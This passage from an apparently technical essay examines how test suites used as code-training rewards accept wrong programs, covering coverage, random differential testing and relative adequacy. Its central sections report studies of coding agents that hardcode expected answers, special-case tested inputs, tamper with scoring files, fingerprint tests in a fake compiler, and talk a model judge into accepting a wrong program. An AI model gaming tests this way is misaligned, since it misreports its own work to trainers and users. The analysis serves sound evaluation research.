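- In 13, they checked too little of the result. A test for Django's `Paginator`, for example, converted its pages to plain lists before comparing them, so it accepted code that returned plain lists.
- In 6, they ignored the surrounding environment, such as a password variable that was already set.

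Only the 15 untaken paths, about a fifth of the gaps, would by definition show up in coverage of the reference. Coverage might also reveal some of the missing inputs, but not the weak checks.

Li and colleagues compared their tests with those of UTBoost, an earlier method that finds weak test suites by examining patches that agents submitted. UTBoost's tests rejected 129 of the same agents' accepted patches, and only 14 of these were among the 329. If UTBoost's rejections were right, tests derived from altered copies of the reference missed 115 incorrect patches that tests derived from other programs caught.

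### Correct answers that arrive too late

Coverage records whether a line ran, and a program can be unacceptable because of how often its lines run. A problem from the Japanese contest site AtCoder (ABC139C) gives a row of squares with heights. A player starts on any square and may step right as long as the next square is no higher. The task is to find the largest possible number of steps. A natural solution tries every starting square:

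```python
def max_moves(h):
    best = 0
    for i in range(len(h)):
        j = i
        while j + 1 < len(h) and h[j + 1] <= h[j]:
            j += 1
        best = max(best, j - i)
    return best
```

A program that scans forward from each square, counting steps until the next square is higher, always gives the correct answer, and a single test on the list (2, 1) covers every statement and branch. But if all $N$ squares are in descending order, every scan runs to the end of the row, for a total of $N(N-1)/2$ steps. With $N = 100{,}000$ that is about 5 billion steps, which would take Python minutes, and contests usually allow a few seconds. A faster program goes through the row once, counting the current run of steps and resetting the count to zero whenever the next square is higher.

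Random inputs do not expose the problem, even large ones. If the heights are random and all different, a scan takes at least $k$ steps only when the first $k + 1$ squares happen to be in descending order, which has probability $1/(k+1)!$. The average length of a scan is then

$$\sum_{k \ge 1} \frac{1}{(k+1)!} = e - 2 \approx 0.72,$$

so the slow program needs only about 72,000 steps for 100,000 random squares.

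He, Choi and colleagues (2026) use this problem in *HardTestGen* to explain why they generate tests in four ways. The slow program passes on small inputs written by a language model, random inputs, and inputs chosen to produce each class of output. It times out on a descending row of 100,000 squares, which appears only in the fourth type, worst-case inputs generated by code that a model writes.

They also report that 46 percent of the programs that pass the tests of CodeContests, a widely used set of contest problems, are too slow. Model-written tests seem particularly weak at catching slow programs. *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* (2025) scored tests written by 15 language models on each type of fault, and every model scored lower on programs that exceed the time limit than on programs that give wrong answers. GPT-4.1, for example, scored 20.9 on slow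 programs and 42.0 on wrong answers.

He, Choi and colleagues evaluated their tests by running them on model-written programs and comparing the verdicts with known labels, a procedure described in an earlier version, *HARDTESTGEN* (2025). Among programs by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small model, 42.4 percent of those that passed the small inputs written by a model were correct, compared with 79.2 percent of those that passed all four types of test. On the hardest problems, the figure rose from 8.0 to 55.9 percent. Part of the gain comes from catching wrong answers, so these figures do not isolate the effect of testing running time.

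A test suite can catch programs that are too slow by including large inputs chosen to trigger worst-case behavior and enforcing a time limit. Coverage of the reference or the candidate doesn't measure running time.

### Measuring coverage on the candidate

One simple response to cases like Program B and the SymPy patch with the undefined name is to measure coverage on the program being judged. The trainer runs the suite on a candidate as usual. If the candidate passes, the trainer runs the suite again with a tool such as Coverage.py, measuring only the candidate's own file or, in a repository, the lines that its patch changed. The tool lists the lines and branches that never ran. Candidates that fail need no second run because their reward is already 0. The two runs are separate because the tool slows the program and could push a correct one over the time limit.

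For short programs, running the candidates again to measure coverage takes little compute. He, Sharma and David (2026), in *Using Semantic Distance to Estimate Uncertainty in LLM-Based Code Generation*, ran ten candidates on ten inputs each in about 2.7 seconds per task, or 27 milliseconds per run, without measuring coverage. At that speed, the training run described earlier, with 786,000 candidates, would need about 118 hours of processor time to run every candidate once more on 20 tests. Spread over many processors, that is little compared with the training itself, even if the coverage tool slows the programs several times over. Repository tasks take far longer, because a single run of a project's tests can take minutes.

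He, Sharma and David also measured coverage on candidates. Their aim was to predict whether a program is correct from how much ten attempts at the same task disagree, and they wanted to know whether their inputs exercised the code. On LiveCodeBench, a set of 1,055 programming problems, they found:

| Model | First attempt passes all tests | Lines executed | Branches taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 30.8% | 93.7% | 88.8% |
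| GPT-4o-mini | 49.2% | 93.7% | 88.9% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 60.5% | 91.9% | 87.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 82.7% | 91.7% | 87.9% |

The researchers generated these inputs, ten per task, by altering the benchmark's own inputs rather than taking them from a reward suite. Between 20 and 27 percent of the runs crashed, which cuts a program short and probably lowers its coverage. A real reward suite could produce higher or lower coverage.

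Even so, the table gives reason not to read too much into unexecuted code. The share of correct first attempts rises from 31 to 83 percent while coverage hardly changes. In Claude Opus 4.5's programs, most of which were correct, about one branch in eight never ran. These averages cannot show whether a model's wrong programs have lower coverage than its correct ones, but they suggest that correct programs routinely contain code that ten inputs miss.

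### What to do with code that never ran

The bluntest response is to withhold the reward from any candidate with unexecuted code. But a correct candidate may include a check for invalid years, which no legitimate test can trigger:

```python
def is_leap(y):
    if y < 1:
        raise ValueError
    return y % 4 == 0 and (y % 100 != 0 or y % 400 == 0)
```

The four-year suite executes 2 of this program's 3 statements and takes 1 of its 2 branch outcomes, the same coverage as for Program B. A coverage threshold therefore either rewards Program B or penalizes this program for a harmless check.

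Withholding reward would also teach the policy to write code that hides gaps in the tests. Program B can be written on one line as `return y % 4 == 0 and (y < 1582 or y % 100 != 0 or y % 400 == 0)`. This version makes the same 12 mistakes but has full statement and branch coverage after any single test. Condition coverage would still reveal the gap, because `y < 1582` is never true in the tests and only 7 of the 8 condition outcomes occur.

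A better response is to add tests. The trainer, or a program acting for the trainer, looks for a valid input that reaches the unexecuted code, runs the reference on it to get the expected output, and judges the candidate again. No such input exists for the invalid-year check, so the check can stay. Program B has 1,581 such inputs, but only 12 expose the mistake. If the trainer adds 1492, coverage on Program B reaches 100 percent and the program still passes. Repeating each kind of year on the previously unexecuted side of the branch, for instance with 1200, 1000, 1024 and 1023, exposes the mistake, because Program B wrongly returns `True` for 1000. The new tests then remain in the suite for later candidates.

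A trainer without a trusted reference cannot get the expected outputs this way. In that case, it makes more sense to leave the reward unchanged and record the unexecuted code. If 30 of 200 candidates for a task compare the year with 1582, someone should work out by hand the correct answer for a century year before then.

Researchers have previously combined coverage with a comparison of outputs to test Java virtual machines, the programs that run compiled Java code. Several organisations make their own versions, which are all supposed to behave alike. In *Coverage-directed differential testing of JVM implementations* (2016), Chen, Su and colleagues altered compiled Java files at random and ran them on a reference machine. They kept a file only if it exercised that machine's code in a way that earlier files had not, then ran the kept files on the other machines and looked for disagreements.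 The share of files that caused a disagreement rose from 1.7 percent with existing methods to 11.9 percent. They reported 62 disagreements to the developers, who confirmed many as defects.

Coverage on the reference helped there by producing varied inputs, but the researchers found the defects by running the other implementations and comparing the results. The method should work best where implementations have similar structure, as virtual machines written to one detailed specification probably do. Coverage on the reference does not help find a file that matters only because it triggers a special case in another machine, just as no measurement on Reference 2 would lead a tester to try a year before 1582.

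### Correct programs that fail

Tests that depend on how the reference works, like the sorting test that accepts only one order for ties, can also fail a correct candidate.

*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, those that OpenAI's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in the tests or the description of 59.4 percent. In 35.5 percent of the audited problems, the tests enforced implementation details that the description never mentions, and in 18.8 percent they checked for functionality that it does not ask for.

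OpenAI selected these problems because a strong model often failed them, so the 59.4 percent does not apply to the whole benchmark. It is about 82 problems, or 16 percent of the 500 if all the others were sound.

The task in issue 4551 of the code checker Pylint is to show type annotations in generated diagrams. The developers' fix adds a helper function called `get_annotation`, and their test file imports it by name. A candidate that solves the problem without a function of that name fails with an import error before any test of the diagrams can run. The tests for SymPy issue 18199 check all three problems that the developers' patch fixed, though the task describes only one.

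A test like Pylint's also raises coverage on the reference, because it runs lines of the helper function. Suppose Reference 2 kept its century rule in a helper called `is_common_century`, and the suite tested that helper directly. The test would raise coverage on Reference 2 but fail Reference 1, which has no such function. A trainer who asks for more coverage on the reference without requiring tests to go through the function named in the task may therefore get more false rejections.

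OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, and later in 2026 it audited that benchmark too, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspect. AI agents investigated each of these, with a researcher making the final decision, and judged 200 broken. Engineers working separately, five to a task, judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30 percent of the benchmark is broken and has withdrawn its recommendation.

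The audit again found overly strict tests, but it also found tests that check too little of the requested feature and let incomplete fixes pass. OpenAI calls these "low-coverage tests", where coverage refers to the feature, not the code. The engineers named these tests as the main problem in 9.4 percent of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents did so in 4.1 percent.

According to OpenAI, these tests are strict because developers write the tests in a pull request (a proposed change to a project) to confirm that particular change, and have no reason to allow for other ways of making it.

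The errors an audit finds depend on which programs it starts from. OpenAI's first audit of SWE-bench Verified started from problems that a model often failed, and found tests that reject correct programs. Wang and colleagues started from patches that had passed, and found that the benchmark also has tests that accept wrong ones.

### Checking the tests against several correct solutions

Comparing programs with the reference exposes Program B, but it can also cause false rejections. If a trainer turned every difference that PatchDiff found into a test, the suite would reject all 260 patches, including those that Wang and colleagues could not fault. One of the undecided patches fixes an error in saving a Matplotlib figure to a file. After reloading, the figure's drawing surface is empty under the accepted patch and available under the reference patch. The bug report does not specify which is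 correct, so a fair test would not check it.

If several correct solutions by different people give different outputs on a test, the test probably depends on a choice that the task leaves open. *HardTestGen* uses this check on contest problems, 68 percent of which come with human-written solutions. It runs all the solutions on each generated input and keeps the input only if at least 90 percent of their outputs match. The pipeline produced valid tests for 81.9 percent of the problems.

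The 90 percent threshold is a compromise, because solutions presumed correct may be wrong. Suppose a trainer has ten leap-year solutions, including Program B, which passed a weak suite. On the year 1000, nine return `False` and Program B returns `True`. A rule requiring all ten to agree would discard this test, the only kind that exposes Program B. The 90 percent rule keeps the test, but would discard it if two of the ten solutions were copies of Program B.

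Repository tasks rarely have more than one trusted solution, so *Probe to Generate* runs new tests on rewritten copies of the reference patch. The copies behave identically but have variables renamed, `for` loops turned into `while` loops, or compound conditions split up. It discards any test that fails on a copy, and has a language model screen the rest for dependence on the implementation. Together the two checks removed 23 percent of the candidate tests. Renaming a helper function would expose a test like Pylint's. But the copies keep the reference's algorithm, so a test that wrongly rejects a different algorithm can pass the first check. For example, none of these rewrites would turn Reference 2 into the version that divides by 25 and 16.

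## Programs fitted to the tests

Program B came from a true fact about calendars, applied where the task did not want it. The next two programs owe their form to the four-year suite itself:

```python
# Program C
def is_leap(y):
    return y in (2000, 2024)

# Program D
def is_leap(y):
    return y % 4 == 0 and y != 1900
```

Programs C and D both pass all four tests. Program C stores the two years for which the suite expects `True` and is wrong on the other 968 leap years. Program D is Program A with an exception for 1900, the one test that Program A fails. It is still wrong on the other 29 years that are divisible by 100 but not by 400.

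The four-year suite has 100 percent coverage on both references and on Programs C and D. Condition coverage of Program D is also complete, because 2023 makes the first comparison false, 1900 makes the second false, and 2000 makes both true. Splitting Program C into a chain of `if` statements would not create a gap, because 2000 and 2024 would each reach their own `return` and 2023 would reach the last one.

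Measuring coverage on the candidate exposes Program B, which has unexecuted code because it makes a special case of years that the suite never tries. It does not expose Program C or D, because they make special cases only of years that the suite tries.

### Why some wrong program always passes

A program like Program C exists for every suite that leaves out at least one valid input. Take a suite $T$ with inputs $I_1, \dots, I_m$ and expected outputs $O_1, \dots, O_m$, and a valid input $x^*$ that is not among them. Let $w$ be any output that is wrong for $x^*$, and define the program

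$$s_T(x) = \begin{cases} O_j & \text{if } x = I_j \text{ for some } j \\ w & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

This program gives the expected output on every test, so $R(s_T, T) = 1$, but it is wrong on $x^*$. This holds regardless of who wrote the tests, how many there are, or what score they achieved on the reference, so even a suite with full branch coverage and a perfect mutation score accepts $s_T$.

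In the leap-year task, there are $2^{4000}$ possible functions that answer `True` or `False` for each of 4,000 years. The four-year suite determines four of the answers and leaves $2^{3996}$ functions, only one of which is correct. Testing another year halves that number. Only a suite that tests all 4,000 years rules out every incorrect function, and a program that passes that suite by looking up stored answers is correct. Testing every input is easy here but impossible for a function that takes a list or a text.

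The count makes the problem look worse than it is, because nearly all of those functions are random patterns that no policy would write. The argument shows that a suite cannot guarantee correctness by itself. How often a suite fails in practice depends on which wrong programs the policy is likely to produce, and therefore on how the policy comes to produce them.

### How a policy arrives at such a program

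The simplest way to fit a program to its tests is to read them. An agent that repairs a repository often works in a copy of the project that includes the test files. If it finds `is_leap(1900)` beside the expected answer, it can write Program D without understanding the leap-year rule for centuries.

A policy that cannot read the tests may still work some of them out. Contest problems come with sample inputs and outputs, and the test suite may include them. Many systems also let an agent submit several times and see what went wrong. If this feedback includes the failing input and the expected output, the agent has in effect read that test. Even a bare pass or fail gives a little information, and a policy in training receives it hundreds of times for the same problem.

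Training can also favour a wrong program when the policy has no information about the tests. If some candidates apply the full rule and others are Program A, all of them pass the two-year suite, so the update strengthens Program A as much as the correct program. If Program A is shorter or already more common in the policy's output, it may come to dominate.

A model may also tamper with the files that define or score a task, and no choice of test inputs addresses this. In *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026), two of eight models learned to tamper in this way from reinforcement learning alone.

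Hidden tests, whose inputs and expected outputs the policy cannot read, prevent it from copying answers. They also prevent it from inferring answers, provided that the feedback reveals nothing and the samples in the description are not the whole suite. A wrong program can still pass by luck. If the suite does not include 1900, for example, Program A passes whether or not the policy can see the tests.

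### Held-out tests and model judges

Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EVILGENIE*, made it easy for agents to read the tests and compared ways of catching those that misused them. They gave three commercial coding agents ten minutes on each of 154 hard contest problems from LiveCodeBench. For each problem, the agent received a folder with the problem description, an empty solution file, the tests and a script to run them. The researchers withheld a random 30 percent of the tests, up to ten per problem, and did not tell the agents.

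The researchers distinguished programs with hardcoded answers from what they called heuristic solutions, which use a method that doesn't solve the problem in general. One such program tried every possibility on small inputs and printed 0 for all larger ones. According to a comment in the code, most large test cases probably had the answer 0.

They also separated out nine problems whose tests contradicted the description or accepted only one of several valid answers. One of these problems is to find positive integers $A$ and $M$ such that the smallest positive $n$ for which $M$ divides $A^n - 1$ is a given number $N$. For $N = 1$, any $A$ works with $M = 1$, but the test accepted only the pair (20250126, 1).

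| | Codex (GPT-5) | Claude Code (Sonnet 4) | Gemini CLI (2.5 Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardcoded answers, 145 sound problems | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0% |
| Heuristic solutions, 145 sound problems | 0.7% | 20.7% | 0% |
| Hardcoded answers, 9 defective problems | 44.4% | 33.3% | 22.2% |

The percentages in the last row are rough because they represent four, three and two programs. But the difference from the first row is large, and it makes sense because storing the expected answer may be the only way to pass tests that reject correct programs. A false rejection in a reward suite therefore wastes a good candidate and can leave programs like Program C as the only ones that earn a reward.

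Fourteen programs passed all the visible tests but failed at least one held-out test. The researchers read them and found that seven contained stored answers, three were heuristic solutions, and four were genuine attempts. Three of the genuine attempts were too slow and one missed an edge case. On the sound problems, no program with stored answers passed the held-out tests, but three of Claude Code's heuristic solutions passed both the visible and held-out tests. Gabor and colleagues attribute this to a poor spread of test cases in the original benchmark. Tests set aside from a suite have the same gaps as the suite, so they catch programs that memorised particular inputs more reliably than programs that exploit a missing kind of input.

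The alternative detector was a language model that read the problem description and the final program, but not the tests. With GPT-5 as the judge, it gave one false alarm on the sound problems and missed none of the known cases. On the defective problems, it gave two false alarms and missed two known cases. The 308 programs from Codex and Claude Code included only 12 known cases, and the researchers read few of the programs that no detector had flagged, so the judge may have missed others that nobody found. The researchers conclude that the judge was highly effective and that held-out tests added little.

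That conclusion is about detecting dishonest programs, but a trainer has to decide which programs to reward. The comparison counts the four honest attempts as false alarms, yet all four were incorrect, so a reward suite should reject them. Correctly judging a slow program to be an honest attempt doesn't help the trainer decide whether to reward it. The judge is more useful for programs like the three heuristic solutions, which no available test could catch.

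### Tests that no honest program can pass

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered tests to contradict the task description. Any program that passes must therefore violate the description, so there is no need to judge honesty. In one version, a language model changed a single expected output. In the other, it added a second test with the same input as an existing test but a different expected output. The researchers made 103 tasks of each kind from LiveCodeBench and 349 from SWE-bench Verified. For the SWE-bench tasks, they discarded any altered test that the reference patch or an empty patch could pass.

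The models had instructions to follow the description and stop if a test was wrong. GPT-5 still passed 76 percent of the SWE-bench tasks with one altered answer, but only 2.9 percent of the LiveCodeBench ones. These figures include tampering as well as programs written to fit the tests. On those SWE-bench tasks, OpenAI's models mostly wrote programs that check for the tested case, much as Program D checks for 1900.

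Several changes to the setting made a large difference:

- Hiding the tests brought the pass rate on the impossible SWE-bench tasks close to zero, but also lowered the models' scores on the original tasks.
- Allowing several submissions, with reports of the failures, raised the average pass rate on the original SWE-bench tasks from 80 to 83 percent. It raised the rate on those with contradictory tests from 33 to 38 percent.
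- Offering an explicit way to report a faulty task cut GPT-5's rate on the contradictory tests from 54 to 9 percent, and that of OpenAI's o3 from 49 to 12. It had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

Hiding the tests was almost certain to work in this experiment, because a model that cannot see an altered answer has no reason to make that particular mistake. Most of the few programs that passed tried to allow for a range of unexpected tests. The result confirms that hiding tests prevents copying, but it has no bearing on wrong programs that pass by luck, since a program rarely arrives by luck at an answer that contradicts the description. Part of the loss on the original tasks probably comes from tests like Pylint's, since a model that cannot see the tests has to guess names such as `get_annotation`.

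Zhong and colleagues also tested model judges, with less encouraging results than EvilGenie's. Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 detected 86 to 89 percent of the passes on the contest tasks. On the SWE-bench tasks, Sonnet 4 detected 42 to 50 percent and Opus 4 57 to 65 percent. In one case that a judge missed, the task was to stop Django from using outdated names for two database options. The altered test expected the outdated name to take priority. The model wrote code to match, and the judge accepted its explanation that this was for backward compatibility.

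None of these models was trained against the judge whose accuracy the researchers measured. If a trainer made the judge's verdict part of the reward, training would favour programs that the judge wrongly approved, as it now favours programs that the tests wrongly accept. Detection rates measured beforehand would then be too high.

### Repairs selected by a suite

Software engineers encountered programs fitted to tests before language models wrote code. Automated program repair tools take a faulty program and a test suite, and try edits until every test passes. In *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, Smith, Barr and colleagues (2015) examined whether such repairs were correct or only matched the tests. They studied GenProg and TrpAutoRepair, which edit a program by deleting code and copying it from elsewhere in the program. Both tools use information about which tests pass and which lines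 each test runs. They cannot interpret a test's expected answer, so any fitting comes solely from selecting edits that pass the tests.

The researchers collected 998 faulty programs that students had written for six short C assignments in an introductory course. Each assignment had two test suites. The instructor wrote one from the assignment's description, dividing the possible inputs into kinds and choosing one of each. The researchers built the other from the instructor's reference solution, using KLEE, a tool that analyses a program's paths and generates inputs to reach them. They added tests by hand where KLEE's fell short of full branch coverage. A trainer who requires 100 percent coverage of the reference solution gets this second kind of suite.

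When the tools repaired programs using the instructor's suite, the median repair passed 75 percent of the coverage-based suite. Repairs fitted to the coverage-based suite passed a smaller share of the instructor's tests, and the difference was large and statistically significant for both tools. The coverage-based suites had more tests, 53 over the six assignments compared with the instructor's 42.

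One repair shows what went wrong. The assignment was to return the median of three numbers. The coverage-based suite contained these six tests:

| Input | Expected median |
|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| (2, 0, 1) | 1 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 0 |
| (0, 1, 0) | 0 |
| (0, 2, 1) | 1 |
| (0, 2, 3) | 2 |

GenProg's repair returns the third number whenever the second is smaller than the first, unless an earlier check has already returned. This is right for (2, 0, 1), the only test in the coverage-based suite whose second number is smaller than its first. It is wrong for (6, 2, 8), where it returns 8, and for (8, 6, 2), where it returns 2. The instructor's suite contains both inputs because it includes 2, 6 and 8 in all six orders. The coverage-based suite covers every branch of the reference with only three of the six possible orders. The student's program failed one of the instructor's seven tests before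 the repair and two after it.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of coverage, because the suites had different authors and half of the coverage-based tests for the median contain repeated numbers, which hid mistakes in the student's code. A careful tester could build a better suite with the same coverage. But the experiment resembles a trainer's situation, and full coverage of the reference did not protect against a search that kept any program that passed the tests.

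Smith and colleagues also gave the tools random samples of the instructor's tests, and repairs fitted to larger samples passed more of the held-out tests. They describe this as a benefit of higher coverage, but they varied the share of the tests that the tool could use rather than coverage itself. The students, who could see only how many tests their programs passed, also produced solutions that failed held-out tests, at a rate not significantly different from the tools'. Le, Thung and colleagues (2018), in *Overfitting in semantics-based automated program repair*, later found that repairs also overfit when a tool derives them by logical analysis of the program instead of trying edits.

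### Large programs and separate features

Language models now write programs thousands of times the size of these student exercises, and the number of ways to combine a program's features grows much faster than the number of features. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, built a benchmark around this. It has 30 tasks, from a parser for the JSON data format with a reference implementation of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. Agents can run the visible tests, which check one feature each. Held-out tests combine the same features in ways that the description requires, and the reference implementation passes both sets. The researchers measure the difference

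$$\Delta(c) = s_{\text{val}}(c) - s_{\text{test}}(c),$$

where $s_{\text{val}}(c)$ is the share of visible tests that program $c$ passes and $s_{\text{test}}(c)$ is the share of held-out tests.

Every agent scored close to 100 percent on the visible tests, but the held-out scores varied widely. The 90th-percentile gap between visible and held-out scores grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the size of the reference implementation, though size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

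One experiment produced a much larger version of Program C. An agent asked to write a compiler for the C language produced a 2,900-line program that recognised each visible test by a fingerprint of its text and looked up the output, which the agent had obtained from an existing compiler. This program passed 97 percent of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. The same run had earlier produced a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the held-out ones. The search procedure kept the lookup program because it had the higher visible score. Reinforcement learning with that score as its reward would make the same choice.

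Such deliberate shortcuts were rare. More often, the code an agent wrote for one feature did not work with its code for the others. In one SQL database, separate functions handled joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups, and each passed its tests. But a query that joined two tables and then grouped by a column from the second one failed, because the grouping code had no information about that column. The database passed all the visible tests but only 35 percent of the held-out ones.

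Zhao and colleagues call $\Delta$ the "reward hacking gap" and treat any positive value as a sign that an agent has gamed the tests. That seems too strong, because the held-out tests combine features and are therefore harder. Ordinary bugs in a program that wasn't written to game the tests would also produce a positive gap. The cause matters less in training, since a reward based on the visible tests overrates the program either way.

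They then gave the agents better visible tests, including ones that combined features. The gap fell from 35 to 9 points for the SQL database but rose by 25 points for the C compiler, and it barely changed on several tasks. The researchers suggest that richer tests help when a model can do the work but lacks a signal to do it, and that otherwise the model struggles to satisfy more demands at once.

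Claude's C Compiler, which Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under human supervision, passes the GCC torture tests, an established suite of more than 900 C programs, but it handles invalid programs poorly. On the SpecBench compiler task, it passed 97.8 percent of the visible tests and 83.3 percent of the 299 held-out ones. Nearly all the difference came from 61 tests with invalid programs, which a compiler should reject. For example, it accepted a program that declared the same variable twice. The torture tests do not check whether a compiler rejects invalid code, so developing against them would not have exposed this weakness. Half of the held-out tests came from the torture suite, which the compiler already passed, so 83.3 percent probably overstates how well it does on unfamiliar tests.

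### Comparing with the reference on fresh random inputs

All of these programs passed because the tests were a fixed list. A trainer with a reference solution can make new tests. After a candidate passes the suite, the trainer runs both the candidate and the reference on randomly drawn valid inputs and withholds the reward if any outputs differ. Because each candidate gets new inputs, storing answers to earlier tests doesn't help.

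If a candidate is wrong on a share $e$ of the valid inputs, each random draw misses the error with probability $1 - e$, and $n$ independent draws all miss it with probability $(1-e)^n$. For a 95 percent chance of detection, this must be at most 0.05, so

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1 - e)},$$

rounded up. For small $e$ this is roughly $3/e$. The leap-year programs give:

| Program | Wrong years out of 4,000 | Error rate $e$ | Random years needed |
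|---|---|---|---|
| C (stored answers) | 968 | 24.2% | 11 |
| A (divisible by 4) | 30 | 0.75% | 398 |
| D (divisible by 4 and not 1900) | 29 | 0.725% | 412 |
| B (century rule only from 1582) | 12 | 0.3% | 998 |

The crudest program is the easiest to catch. Testing on ten random years would expose Program C 94 percent of the time but Program D only 7 percent of the time. Ten is the most tests that EvilGenie held out for any problem.

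Drawing new test inputs for each candidate helps even when there are too few to detect a wrong program reliably. With 100 random years per candidate, Program D passes about 48 percent of the time. If the trainer drew 100 years once and used them for every candidate, Program D would have about a 48 percent chance of always passing, and training could then settle on it. If the trainer draws new years for each candidate, Program D earns on average about half the reward of a correct program, so the update favours the correct program whenever the policy writes both.

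The running time is acceptable for short functions. Small programs on LiveCodeBench took 27 milliseconds per run, so 998 runs would take about 27 seconds, and only candidates that pass the suite need them. A single process could test a function as simple as `is_leap` on all 4,000 years in much less time.

### Where random comparison fails

The formula measures errors on inputs drawn from the trainer's distribution. Catching an error that affects one input in $2^{32}$, the number of values of an ordinary 32-bit integer, would take about 13 billion draws. Rare kinds of input are often the important ones. Random decimal numbers almost never tie, so they would not expose a mistake in how a sorting function treats ties, and a random row of squares does not slow down the AtCoder program that fails on a long descending row.

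Drawing from each kind of input separately greatly reduces the number of tests needed. Among the 30 years divisible by 100 but not by 400, Program B is wrong on 12, or 40 percent, so 6 random years of that kind give a 95 percent chance of exposing it, compared with 998 from the whole range. One such year is enough to expose Program A or Program D. But the trainer must know that this kind of year matters, either from the description or from reading programs, and SpecBench's compiler case shows that a well-known suite can leave out a kind of input entirely.

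Random comparison also depends more heavily on the reference than a fixed suite does. If Program A were the reference, a correct candidate would disagree with it on 30 years, and 398 random years would include at least one of them 95 percent of the time. The check would then reject nearly every correct program and accept every copy of Program A. Drawing more inputs would make the reward even more likely to penalize programs that don't share the reference's mistakes.

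When a task has several valid outputs, as with the integers $A$ and $M$, comparing outputs for equality rejects correct programs. The trainer then needs a checker, a program that tests whether an output meets the requirements. A checker is easy to write for the integer problem, at least for small $N$, but may be impossible to write for a task with a vague description.

### Searching for inputs where programs disagree

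A reader who sees the number 1582 in Program B would try a century year before 1582 instead of drawing 998 random years. *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* trains a model to search in this way. The model receives a problem and two candidate programs, which it can run. It must write a small generator that produces a valid input on which the two programs give different outputs. Its reward is 1 if the outputs differ, 0 if they agree and −1 if the input is invalid.

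To measure how poorly random inputs work, the researchers first had a model write 64 programs per problem, ran them all on a set of inputs, and chose the program whose outputs agreed most often with the others'. On problems from the USA Computing Olympiad, choosing by 16 of the benchmark's own test inputs worked much better than choosing by 64 random ones. More random inputs improved the choice only a little. Inputs from the trained model worked better than random inputs on all three benchmarks in this comparison, and better than the benchmark's own inputs on the Olympiad problems.

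If two candidates give different outputs for an input that has only one valid output, at least one of them is wrong. The disagreement does not show which one, and comparing the two cannot reveal errors they share. Program A and Program D disagree only on 1900, which the four-year suite already includes. Program A and Program B disagree on the 18 century years after 1582 that Program B gets right. On the 12 earlier century years, all three programs are wrong in the same way, so they would vote unanimously for the wrong answer. Smith and colleagues found something similar when they used majority vote to combine several tool-generated repairs of the same bug. In most cases the combination did no better than single repairs, because the repairs were not diverse enough.

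With a trusted reference, the search can compare each candidate with it directly. PatchDiff, built by Wang and colleagues, does this for repository patches, where inputs can't be drawn at random the way a year can. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), 215 of the 260 patches that PatchDiff flagged had passed the projects' other tests. The remaining 45 were among the 68 that those tests had caught, so PatchDiff missed 23 patches that the existing tests, written without knowledge of the candidates, had rejected.

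## Coverage as a minimum requirement for reward suites

The four-year suite fully covers both references and still accepts Programs B, C and D, so full coverage is not enough to qualify a suite for use as a reward. It could still be a minimum requirement, in which case a trainer can discard any task whose tests leave part of the reference unexecuted.

Whether coverage is necessary depends on what "necessary" means. Any suite that omits a valid input accepts some wrong program, whatever its coverage. Coverage matters as a separate requirement only if a gap in it causes a suite to accept wrong programs that a suite without the gap would catch, and the policy is likely to write those programs.

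### The argument for requiring coverage

Suppose valid inputs can reach some branch of a deterministic reference solution, but no test does. However the code in that branch is changed, the program still runs the same statements as the original on every test, so it produces the same outputs and earns a reward of 1. The suite therefore accepts any change to that branch, including changes that make the program mishandle valid inputs.

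Reference 2 has few enough such versions to count. Each of its four `return` statements returns a constant, so choosing `True` or `False` for each gives 16 programs, of which one is correct. The four-year suite reaches all four statements and rejects all 15 wrong versions. Without 1900, the suite accepts one wrong version, which behaves exactly like Program A. The two-year suite reaches only two of the four statements and accepts three wrong versions, the worst of which is wrong on 40 years.

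This argument needs no experiment, only the assumptions that valid inputs reach the branch and that the task determines the right answer there. It shows what happens when a suite misses a branch, but it shows much less about what happens when a test reaches one. For example, if the century line in Reference 2 were `return y < 1582` instead of `return False`, the program would behave exactly like Program B. The four-year suite runs that line on 1900 and still accepts the program.

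### Relative adequacy

*Two Notions of Correctness and Their Relation to Testing* (Budd and Angluin, 1982) helps make the claim precise by defining two senses in which test data can demonstrate that a program is correct. In the stronger sense, a program that passes the tests must be correct on every input, while the weaker sense only requires the tests to distinguish the program from others in a chosen set.

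The weaker notion adapts easily to reward suites. Let $D$ be the set of valid inputs, $f(x)$ the correct output for $x$, and $\Phi$ a class of programs. A suite $T$ is adequate relative to $\Phi$ if it rejects every incorrect program in $\Phi$:

$$\text{for every } Q \in \Phi: \quad \text{if } Q(x) \neq f(x) \text{ for some } x \in D, \text{ then } Q(t) \neq f(t) \text{ for some } t \in T.$$

If $\Phi$ contains all programs, only a suite with every valid input is adequate, but an empty suite is enough if $\Phi$ contains only correct programs. The four-year suite is adequate relative to the 16 versions of Reference 2, but not if the class also includes Program B.

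Coverage is strictly necessary for some classes. If $\Phi$ contains, for each branch that valid inputs reach, a version of the reference that is wrong only behind that branch, an adequate suite has to take every such branch. For other classes it need not. Consider a suite with just two tests, the years 1000 and 1996:

| Suite | Statements of Reference 2 executed | Program A | Program B | Program C | Program D |
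|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000, 1900, 2024, 2023 | 100% | rejected | accepted | accepted | accepted |
| 1000, 1996 | 71% | rejected | rejected | rejected | rejected |

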